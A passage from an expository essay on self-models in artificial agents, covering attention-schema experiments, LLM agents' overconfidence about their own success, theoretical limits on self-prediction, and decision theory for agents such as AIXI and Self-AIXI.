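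An artificial agent allows a more direct test, because the experimenter can remove the schema and leave everything else in place. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small neural network to catch a falling ball on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. Random noise covered the grid except inside a movable spotlight of 3 by 3 pixels. The network had to keep the spotlight on the ball for ten steps and then have a paddle under the ball. A second grid, the attention schema, showed only where the spotlight was.

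The network gained half a point for each step with the ball in the spotlight and lost half a point for each step without it. After 150,000 training games, it scored about 3.5 out of 5, keeping the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 of the 10 steps. Networks trained with the second grid blank scored about 0.4, which corresponds to 5.4 steps. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers blanked the grid after training, but this is less informative, since a network usually performs worse when it loses an input it has learned to rely on.

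The networks without a schema could in principle have found the spotlight, because it was the one clear patch in a noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might have been enough to find it without a schema. So the experiment supports the modest claim that a self-model helps. It doesn't show whether a system would develop one by itself, since the researchers built this one in and kept it accurate.

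Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*. Their second grid contained a square that the agent could move freely and that was not tied to the spotlight.

| Agent | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square freely | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
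| Trained to move the square, which then moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its own attention. A separate network could work out the spotlight's exact position 60 percent of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81 percent of the time from the picture and the square together. The square did not follow the spotlight exactly, but a perfect copy was no more useful. The square mattered most at intermediate levels of noise. When noise turned every pixel outside the spotlight black, the agent could see where the spotlight was, and moving the square at random did little harm. This fits well with the extra premise that an agent benefits from representing an internal state when that state matters to the task and the agent can't easily work it out from its input.

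However, Piefke and colleagues removed the memory that the 2021 agent had. Their agent saw only the current picture, so the square was also its only way to store information. They point out that an agent with a memory might need a schema less. Their design also fixed the square's size and allowed it only three moves.

An attention schema may also help agents work together. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), agents with a schema were better at classifying what other agents were attending to, and other agents could classify their attention more easily. Pairs of agents that had to predict each other while painting a scene also did better when they had a schema.

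### Networks that predict their own activity

Why would a self-model make an agent easier for others to read? One possibility is that a system learning to predict itself also becomes more predictable. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested this by giving networks an extra task. Besides classifying handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, each network had to predict the activity of some of its own units. Training minimised

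w_c L_c + w_s (â − a)² / n,

where L_c is the classification error, a the actual activity of the n chosen units, â the network's prediction of it, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Training can shrink the second term by improving the prediction or by changing the activity so that it is easier to predict.

The networks did become simpler. The connections in their final layer varied less in strength, and the estimated number of parameters each network effectively used was lower. On digits, this estimate generally fell further as the weight on self-prediction rose. Accuracy stayed about the same or dropped slightly on digits and photographs, and improved slightly on film reviews. In the smallest digit networks, a heavy weight on self-prediction ruined classification.

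These networks may not have had much of a self-model. In the digit network, the final layer received the activity it had to predict, so it could have succeeded by copying. The network also made no use of its predictions, and the researchers removed the outputs that carried them before measuring complexity. In Minsky's terms, those outputs were at most a model for the researchers. The experiment is better evidence that training a network to predict itself makes it simpler than that a network benefits from consulting a model of itself.

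*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a more demanding task, in which a network learns to predict how its performance would change if someone altered part of its structure. Copying its present activity does not help with this task. The method resembles the way the four-legged robot tested its own body, except that the network experiments on its own computation.

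### Knowing one's own chances

Whatever a system knows about its attention or memory, it often has to decide whether to attempt a task at all. Suppose the owner asks the robot to carry a vase upstairs. Success is worth 10 points and breaking the vase costs 40. Asking the owner to help is worth 4, because the vase gets upstairs but the owner has to stop working. Leaving the vase where it is is worth 0. If the robot's chance of success is p, an attempt is worth

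10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

on average, so the robot should try alone only if p is above 0.88. If its true chance is 0.7, trying costs it 5 points on average. A robot that believes its chance is 0.95 expects to gain 7.5 and tries anyway, ending up 9 points worse off than if it had asked for help.

The robot may also need to revise its estimate on the way. If the vase slips a little on the stairs and the chance of success falls to 0.6, carrying on has an expected value of −10, so the robot should put the vase down on the landing.

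A robot that only ever carries this vase could manage with the rule "always ask". But to choose well between trying and leaving vases with every possible penalty for breakage, it must act according to its chance of success, p. It should risk a vase that loses 10 points if broken when p is above 0.5, and one that loses 90 only when p is above 0.9. The penalty at which it stops trying reveals p, just as the either-or goals revealed the chance of crossing the threshold. Nayebi proves a similar result for choices between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with known odds. With ten tickets, whose chances run from 5 to 95 percent in steps of 10, perfect choices determine the event's probability to within 5 percentage points. The proof concerns events that follow a fixed series of actions. A robot carrying a vase can adjust its grip, but the reasoning about penalties still holds.

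Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, face the same decision. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew its own abilities perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

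Every model overestimated its own abilities, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts and made more money, mainly because it became more cautious. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so they earned less than they could have mostly because those estimates were too high.

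Barkan and colleagues asked models to re-estimate their chances of success after every step of longer programming tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks and asked a second agent, built on the same model, to estimate the first agent's chances.

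| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the attempt | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models discriminated slightly worse after seeing the finished work than before starting, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the agent more confident. Falling confidence during the work was no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three-quarters, but it fell at least as far on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

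More recent models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The worst, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, was off by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but by less than their performance fell.

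### Knowledge of the agent or of the task?

The robot could base an accurate estimate on different kinds of knowledge. It could use a general fact about vases, that tall ones are hard for anyone to carry. It could use its log, which shows that it drops three in ten. The log counts as a small self-model because it is about the robot's own abilities, but the owner could keep the same log. Or the robot could use the fact that its grip is weak today, which is the only one of the three that requires it to keep track of its present condition.

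Average overconfidence is weak evidence of which of these an agent has, because someone who knows nothing about the agent's workings can correct it. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment almost eliminated the calibration error in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. The adjustment doesn't make the model better at distinguishing its successes from its failures, so this ability, called discrimination, is the more useful measure.

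Discrimination can also be misleading. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to state its chance of success at every step, and rewarded it according to how well each estimate matched the final outcome. On recorded attempts at tasks in three simulated environments, discrimination rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained model in two of the three environments.

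Hathidara therefore also trained an agent that made several attempts at each task, and compared successes with failures on the same task, so that task difficulty could not explain the differences. From its first step, the trained agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at predicting which of its attempts at a given task would succeed, with only some early signs of this ability in one environment. It had mostly learned which tasks were hard for it, which is closer to the robot's log than to knowledge of its grip.

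Even a log of an agent's own results mixes the effects of the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, as the robot's 70 percent success rate at the threshold did. To separate them, an experimenter could change the agent and keep the tasks the same. If the experimenter wears down the pads on the robot's gripper, a forecast based on the log will stay at 70 percent until enough vases have broken to lower the average, whereas a robot that models its grip separately can lower its forecast as soon as it feels the first vase slip. The experimenter could test a language-model agent the same way, by making one of its tools unreliable and checking whether its forecasts fall only for the tasks that need that tool.

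## How complete a model of oneself can be

A robot that models its grip separately could go on to model its motors, its memory and its planning, but it is not obvious how far it could get. Minsky held that a machine can have a model of itself "complete in all detail". But Pearl and Mackenzie write in the last chapter of *The Book of Why*, "Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions", that no machine can process a complete copy of its own software. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, and concludes that such an agent "can't fit inside its own head".

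Minsky's claim is about a machine's program, which is a fixed text, while Demski and Garrabrant's is about every detail of the agent, including the current contents of its memory. Pearl and Mackenzie give no argument for their claim, and taken literally it is false, because a program can easily process its own text. They are right if they mean that no machine can work out everything its software will do.

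### A program that contains its own text

A program that contained its full text would seem to need a copy of itself, with another copy inside that one, and so on forever. This program, in the programming language Python, avoids the problem:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The program prints exactly those two lines. The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The program doesn't need a copy of the copy because it uses the template twice, as the pattern and as the filling. The template is about half as long as the program, but the program can generate the rest from it.

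The program can also do other things with its text. This version counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

The program prints 50, which is its own length. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for anything a program can do with the text of a program, there is a program that does it with its own text. Because of this result, called the recursion theorem, a programmer can include the step "get my own text" in any program. In practice a robot could read its program from a disk, but the theorem shows that this kind of self-reference involves no contradiction.

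As Minsky pointed out, a machine with a description of its own program can also run that program on a made-up case. The household robot could do this to find out whether it would have waited if it had known about the nap. The answer would be right if the made-up case were accurate in every respect that affects the choice.

### Why the whole state does not fit

A program's text can stay the same while it runs, but the contents of its memory change. Suppose the robot's entire memory is 10 bits, and its self-model takes up 6 of them. The memory can be in 1,024 states and the self-model in only 64, so each state of the self-model has to represent 16 states of the memory on average. The self-printing program avoids this problem because the part it does not store can be derived from the part it does. Most possible states of a memory have no such regularity.

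A reader of the online version of *Embedded Agency* objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, but another replied that this works only for infinite sets, while real computers have finite memory. An exact map of a house, lying on the kitchen table in that house, would have to show the table and the map on it, including a smaller map within that map, and so on without end. A real map has to stop somewhere, perhaps by showing itself as a blank rectangle. Minsky stopped the regress in the same way. A machine's model of itself can be much simpler than the machine, and the model inside that model can be empty.

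Physics imposes a similar limit. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) explains why. The observer's state must represent the observer as well as everything else, so different states of the whole system can leave the observer in the same state.

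Suppose the robot has an indicator with two settings, and a lamp is either on or off. Together the indicator and the lamp have four possible states, and two settings are too few to tell all four apart. If the robot sets the indicator to match the lamp, it can learn whether the lamp is on, but only because two of the four states no longer occur. Breuer's result rules out a measurement by the robot that distinguishes every state of a system that includes it, but the robot can still measure the lamp or the strength of its own grip.

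Even with plenty of memory, a system would have trouble keeping a complete model of itself up to date. Minsky noted that a machine cannot analyse exactly what it is doing at each step, because it would never get past the first one. Recording a step takes further steps, which the machine would also have to record. If it has enough storage, it can instead make a complete copy of its memory at one moment and study that later, though the copy will then be out of date.

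A robot's picture of its present state can stay accurate if it is approximate. Measuring the battery uses a little charge, but a reading of 60 percent is still correct afterwards to the nearest percent. The robot can also have a complete record of a past state. A complete record of the past and a rough picture of the present are usually enough. The robot needs the record to find out why it dropped a vase, and a rough estimate of its current grip strength to decide whether to lift the next one.

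### Knowing a decision before making it

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asks whether decision-makers can know their decisions in advance. He defines a decider as a program that receives a yes-or-no problem and either answers it or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. So no program can predict every decider, because it would have to determine which ones never reach a decision.

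A deadline removes this difficulty. If no answer by the deadline counts as "no", one can predict any decider by running it until then. Lloyd, adapting a 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns, proves that no general method can always be faster than running the decider.

1. Number all the deciders and all the problems. Suppose that some predictor can work out any decider's answer to any problem before the deadline.
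2. Build a new decider called Contrary. Given problem k, it uses the predictor to find out how decider k would answer problem k, and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so Contrary also meets the deadline and has a number on the list, say 17.
3. Give Contrary problem 17. It must give the opposite of decider 17's answer to problem 17. But Contrary *is* decider 17, so it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

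The predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the deadline. Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that answer questions about their own decisions, and concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than being oneself. He thinks people feel free because, even if their decisions are already determined, they cannot in general know what they will decide without going through the process of deciding.

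The proof rules out a shortcut that works for every decider, but there can still be shortcuts for particular ones. Lloyd gives an example. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. She didn't need to simulate his deliberations because she had seen him order lunch before, and he could have used the same evidence. Lloyd also claims that predicting a decision takes *on average* at least as much effort as making it, which is more than the proof shows.

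The proof also applies to the number of computing steps, not the number of seconds, so a faster computer could finish simulating the robot before the robot decides. The time a simulation takes matters most when the robot needs the answer before it acts, since it can spend as long as it likes on questions about its past.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Extra speed is no help if a prediction affects its own outcome. Suppose the robot announces at noon whether it will vacuum at three, and one of its programs reads the announcement and makes it do the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, analyse cases like this with two equations. Let P be the announcement and A the action. The announcement is true if P = A, but the contrary program ensures that A = not-P. A true announcement would therefore have to satisfy

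P = not-P,

which has no solution.

Whether there is a true announcement depends on how the robot reacts to it.

| Robot's reaction | "I will vacuum" | "I will not vacuum" |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuums regardless | true | false |
| Stays put regardless | false | true |
| Does what it announced | true | true |
| Does the opposite | false | false |

Rummens and Cuypers expect that when an action depends on its own prediction, there will generally be no correct prediction. With two options, however, a robot that reacts to its announcement can either do what it announced or do the opposite, and only in the second case is no announcement correct. Even the contrary robot can be right if it can announce a probability. If it announces a probability p of vacuuming and then vacuums with probability 1 − p, an announcement of 50 percent is correct.

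The contrary robot does the opposite of whatever it announces, so knowing more about itself does not help it make a true yes-or-no announcement. Suppose it says "I will not vacuum" whenever it can find no true answer. It can then know that it will say this and that it will vacuum at three, but if it announced that it would vacuum, it would not do so. It could still write down the correct prediction and seal it in an envelope, as long as the contrary program had no access to it. An observer outside the robot's world could predict both the announcement and the action.

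The philosopher Michael Scriven thought cases like this revealed an essential unpredictability in people. In *Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, he describes someone who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about choosing well, which he considered common in "cards, business, love, and war". This person has the same information as the predictor, so he can work out the prediction without hearing it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the information still implies what he will do, but the predictor cannot state the conclusion without making it false. Such behaviour also doesn't require free will, since anyone could program a computer to output 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1.

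The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay (1960) argued that merely believing a prediction about your own choice can invalidate it. Suppose a scientist who has a complete description of your brain predicts that you will order tea. If you came to believe this, your brain would change, and the description would no longer be accurate. The scientist could allow for the change, but the new description would be accurate only if you believed it, so you would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that you are not bound to accept any prediction of your choice until you have made up your mind, and that in this sense you are free even if your brain is deterministic.

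Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not you heard and believed it. This is an odd standard, because the scientist's original prediction may be true if nobody tells you about it. Many beliefs about oneself also meet MacKay's standard. Someone who has ordered tea every day for ten years can correctly believe that they will order it tomorrow.

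The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine cannot fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeys classical physics. Two of his three arguments, as Rummens and Cuypers summarise them, are about capacity: a machine cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself. The third uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a machine that answers all such questions with an error message, which is easy to predict. The arguments about capacity are stronger, but they only rule out predicting everything.

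For a household robot, self-defeating predictions are mainly a problem when someone, or some part of the robot, has a reason to make them false. A burglar who learned when the robot expected to patrol the hall would come at another time, so the robot might do well to patrol at a different time than it had predicted. Its forecast that it will need charging by four doesn't have this problem, because nobody has a reason to make it false.

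### A workable blueprint

Pearl and Mackenzie want a machine to have a rough summary of its own software, which is well within these limits. In the AI Podcast interview *Judea Pearl*, Pearl says he has a blueprint of himself, though not in full detail. He gets it by looking at himself as if he were part of the environment, and he can use it to work out how he would perform if he changed something.

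A self-model may need little detail, as a computer's operating system shows. The operating system divides memory and processing time among programs, and since it also uses some of both, it has to include itself in the calculation. Lloyd regards this as a real capacity for self-reference, though far short of self-consciousness. The system needs a figure for how much memory to reserve for itself, but not a description of everything in that memory.

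The household robot's blueprint might contain the entry "The planner puts off noisy jobs when the robot's memory includes a record that someone is asleep." The robot could use this entry to answer the question about the nap immediately, without running its program on a made-up afternoon. The entry would be wrong in unusual cases, such as when guests are due in ten minutes, so the robot could run the program as a check when the question is important. If it had also saved a copy of its memory at the time, it could check whether the nap was missing from it.

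In practice, limits on what a system can inspect may restrict its self-model more than any theorem does. Minsky described how someone learning to read music plays very slowly, recalling a memorised rule for each note. At this stage the player can examine each step before taking it. With practice, the player seems to develop a special mechanism for the task and stops consulting the rules. Minsky compared this to translating a program into a faster form that the machine can run directly. If he was right, a system can lose the ability to inspect how it does a task as it gets better at it.

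The owner may also ask how far to trust the robot's self-model. To answer, the robot needs a model of that self-model, but this can be a single number. If 80 of its last 100 predictions about itself were right, it can say that it would probably have waited, and that about 80 percent of such answers are right. The robot could also estimate how reliable the 80 percent figure is, but it needs no further model if the estimate wouldn't change what it says or does.

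## Predicting one's own choices

Some of the robot's decisions depend on what it will choose later. Suppose it could start a stew at two o'clock that it would have to stir at four. A good stew is worth 10 points, a burnt one costs 5, and not starting is worth 0. If p is the chance that the robot will stir the stew, starting it is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

so the robot should start only if p is above one third. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that much of the point of having intentions lies in planning of this kind. Someone who has settled on stirring at four can treat that as fixed, buy the ingredients beforehand and turn down other invitations for four o'clock.

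Other agents also act on what they expect the robot to do. For example, an owner who expects it to vacuum at three might nap at one. To take the owner's plans into account, the robot needs some idea of what it appears likely to do.

Predicting a choice while making it is harder. It is unclear what "if I did the other thing" means, and people disagree about whether such predictions make sense at all. A system may also treat its own actions as evidence for things that have no connection with them.

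### The five-dollar note and the ten-dollar note

*Embedded Agency* uses the following problem to show how self-knowledge can interfere with choosing. A robot that cares only about money may take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note from a table. Suppose it is already certain that it will take the ten. The usual formula for the expected payoff of an action divides by the probability of that action, so it gives no answer for taking the five, which has probability 0.

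A robot with a structural causal model can delete the equation for its own action and set the action to "five", as it did for the nap, but only if the action is a separate variable in the model. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that has only the full text of its own program and its world's program, and that reasons about both by logical proof. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x is greater than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof, and the ten if a long search turns up nothing.

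If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. Let S be the sentence "If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it, or find another proof that favours the five, and will take the five.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the five and gets 5 dollars.
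3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, and the agent does not take the ten.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much about itself.
5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 states that a system able to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. So S does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

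"If I take the ten, I get 0 dollars" is true, but only because the agent never takes the ten, and any other claim about what would follow from taking it is true for the same reason. The agent's mistake is to use the sentence to decide what to do. More reasoning will not correct this mistake, because the proof is valid, and experience will not correct it either, because the agent never sees what taking the ten would bring.

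The agent could act on the shortest proofs it can find about what each note is worth. In this simple world it would take the ten, since it is easy to prove that doing so yields 10 dollars. But if the world's program is complicated, a proof of this has to trace what the program does and becomes long, while the misleading proof stays short.

Giving the agent some doubt about what it will do removes the division by zero, but the answers may still be bad. Suppose the robot takes the left corridor to its charger on all but one trip in 1,000, when a fault in its circuits sends it right and also makes it crash. In its records, every trip down the right corridor ends in a crash, even though the corridor itself is safe. If the robot therefore avoids that corridor, it will never discover this.

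The robot could test the right corridor by going right on a random 1 percent of trips. Only about one right turn in eleven would then be due to a fault, so the right corridor would soon look much safer. This method works well for corridors, but less well for choices the robot makes only once or for destructive experiments, such as dropping a vase down the stairs.

### Odds on one's own options

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz sets out two of their arguments.

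One argument assumes that a probability is tied to the odds at which someone would bet. Suppose the robot values vacuuming this afternoon at 8 points and mopping at 6, and has time for only one. The owner offers to sell it a ticket that pays a prize if it mops. Buying the ticket and mopping is worth 6 plus the prize minus the price, while vacuuming without the ticket is worth 8, so the robot will pay any price up to the prize minus 2.

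| Prize if the robot mops | Highest price it would pay | Implied probability of mopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 |

A real probability should not depend on the size of the prize, but these figures reflect how much the robot would gain by changing its mind, and without the ticket it would vacuum.

The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless even if they existed. Vacuuming is worth 8 and mopping 6 whether the robot's chance of mopping is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the chance doesn't affect what it should do.

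Rabinowicz argued that supporters of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction had not made a compelling case, and that the thesis would matter less for theories of rational choice than some of them claim. Levi defends the thesis against him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. James Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own acts do not help justify a choice, but that no plausible account of agency can do without them. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek answers many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities about one's own acts.

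The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure a robot's probabilities for its own choices, because offering a bet changes those probabilities, but the robot may still have them. The argument from uselessness works for vacuuming and mopping as long as nobody else is involved. But suppose mopping is worthwhile only if the owner is out, and the owner, who predicts the robot well, goes out whenever vacuuming seems likely. The robot can then use the probability it assigns to vacuuming to help work out whether the owner is at home.

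The disagreement is partly about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the thesis holds if probabilities are defined by betting behaviour, but fails under a trivial extension of that definition. It also argues that Joyce's rejection of the thesis depends on what he means by "intention", "prediction" and "belief". Someone building a robot only needs a program to be able to store a number for each of its options, and the number to be useful sometimes.

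### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A program that does assign probabilities to its own actions can misuse them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box, and a program learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

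The program predicts the expert well. Before the expert chooses, the program gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert reaches for box 1, the program correctly raises the probability that the prize is in that box to one.

Now the program takes the expert's place, but nobody tells it where the prize is. It imitates the expert by choosing each box with the probability it has learned, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose the coin picks box 1. If the program treats this choice like any other observation, Bayes' rule gives

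P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The program is now certain that it will win, and it would have been just as certain if the coin had picked box 2. In fact it will find the frog half of the time. To get the right answer, it has to treat its choice as an intervention, which cuts the connection between the choice and the position of the prize:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = ½.

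It then learns nothing about the boxes until it opens one. The same error is milder if the expert is fallible. With an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the program would be 90 percent sure of winning when it should be 50 percent sure.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering system that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, tells a customer so, and then takes its own statement as evidence that they are. The error does not arise if the program can observe which situation it is in or infer it from its other observations. Drawing conclusions from one's own choice is not always an error, however. If a host puts the prize in whichever box the program chooses, the choice is conclusive evidence of where the prize is. The program therefore needs information about whether the prize was placed before or after the choice, which its records of boxes and prizes do not contain.

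The gambler in the casino was right to treat his inclination as evidence, because drink and blinking lights had produced it. The program chooses by tossing a coin, which has no such connection with the prize. It is therefore mistaken about itself when it interprets its choice as though the expert's knowledge had produced it. With even a one-line model of how it chooses ("I toss a coin"), it could apply Bayes' rule to its own action and still arrive at a probability of one half.

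### An agent outside its world

Theorists have tried to describe an ideal agent that learns and acts as well as possible in any world. The best-known proposal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assigns a weight to every environment that a program could generate, with more weight on those with shorter programs. After each observation, it adjusts the weights using Bayes' rule and then works out which course of action has the highest expected reward.

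AIXI has none of the three difficulties, because it is outside its world. *Embedded Agency* compares it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He has to learn how the game responds to the buttons, but he doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The question "What if I pressed the other button?" always has an answer, and he learns nothing about the game from pressing a button until he sees the result.

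The drawback is that AIXI cannot model a world containing agents like itself, such as a second AIXI. Its hypotheses cover only environments that programs can generate, and no program can do everything AIXI does.

### An agent that predicts itself

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), describe a variant called Self-AIXI, which has beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the action a that maximises

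Σ ω(π) Σ w(ν) Q(π, ν, a),

where ω(π) is its current probability that it is following policy π, w(ν) is its probability that it is in environment ν, and Q(π, ν, a) is the reward it would expect in ν from doing a now and following π afterwards. In other words, it asks how good it would be to do a and then behave as it expects itself to behave.

In the stew example, AIXI plans both steps and values starting the stew at 10, because it assumes that it will make the best choice at four. Self-AIXI uses its record to estimate how likely it is to stir. If the estimate is 50 percent, starting is worth 2.5, so it starts. At four o'clock, stirring is better than letting the stew burn, so it stirs. This improves its record, which makes it value starting more highly next time. In this way, Self-AIXI gradually gains the benefits of long-range planning without searching through long plans. The game-playing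 programs AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar, because they are trained to predict the moves that their own search will select.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, assuming that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers and that it does not go too far wrong when it departs from its usual behaviour. The stew example suggests why the proof needs a condition of this sort. If the record suggests only a 20 percent chance of stirring, starting is worth −2, so the agent leaves the pot alone and may never learn that it would have stirred. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of the original assumptions unjustified and proves that Self-AIXI comes close to optimal without them if it sometimes acts at random.

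In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed one of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. These results are evidence that a self-model helps, in this case by reducing the planning an agent has to do. They do not show that an agent needs a self-model, because AIXI does at least as well by planning everything from scratch.

### Predicting an agent that predicts you

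A designer cannot easily ensure that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, because that policy depends on the agent's beliefs about policies. Adding the current policy to the list changes those beliefs, which may change the policy to one that is not on the list. Two agents that try to predict each other have a similar problem. If each runs the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

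*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein and Taylor, 2015) describes a way around this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A *reflective* oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs A greater than q?", even about programs that consult the same oracle.

A program could still query the oracle on whether it is more than 50 percent likely to output A, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, as with the contrary robot, but a probability of exactly 50 percent would be right. A reflective oracle may therefore answer at random when the probability is exactly q, which is 50 percent here. If it returns yes half of the time, the program outputs A half of the time.

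An agent can find the probability of any action as precisely as it likes by asking about one value of q after another, without running the other agent's program. Fallenstein and Taylor prove that agents of this kind, if they choose by the causal consequences of their actions, will play a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. It also uses the oracles to give a version of Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy.

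No ordinary program can replace the oracle. A program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, but it cannot compute how close each guess is. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, so some of the agreement between their predictions comes from that assumption.

### Playing against a twin

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Each hypothesis its agent considers describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. The agent predicts both its next action and its next observation, and revises its beliefs after each. Observing its own actions can therefore change its beliefs about the rest of the universe.

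Predicting its own choices can also help a system predict other agents that resemble it. Two AI systems may run on the same underlying model, two animals may share genes, and unrelated agents may arrive at the same solution to a problem. If a household robot meets another of the same make in a narrow doorway, it can predict the other's behavior by working out what it would do in the other's place, even if it has never seen two robots meet. A preference for simple hypotheses encourages such reasoning, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs.

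Meulemans and colleagues also let the agent use its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, which is much more controversial. The standard test is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two robots running the same program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. The table gives one robot's payoffs.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 3 | 0 |
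| Robot defects | 5 | 1 |

Let m be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the robot, whichever that is. If the robot cooperates, it expects 3m. If it defects, it expects m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m. Cooperating is better when

3m > 5 − 4m, that is, when m > 5/7.

A robot that reasons from its own choice to its twin's should cooperate if it is more than about 71 percent sure that their choices will match. With an exact copy, a match is certain, so the robot expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

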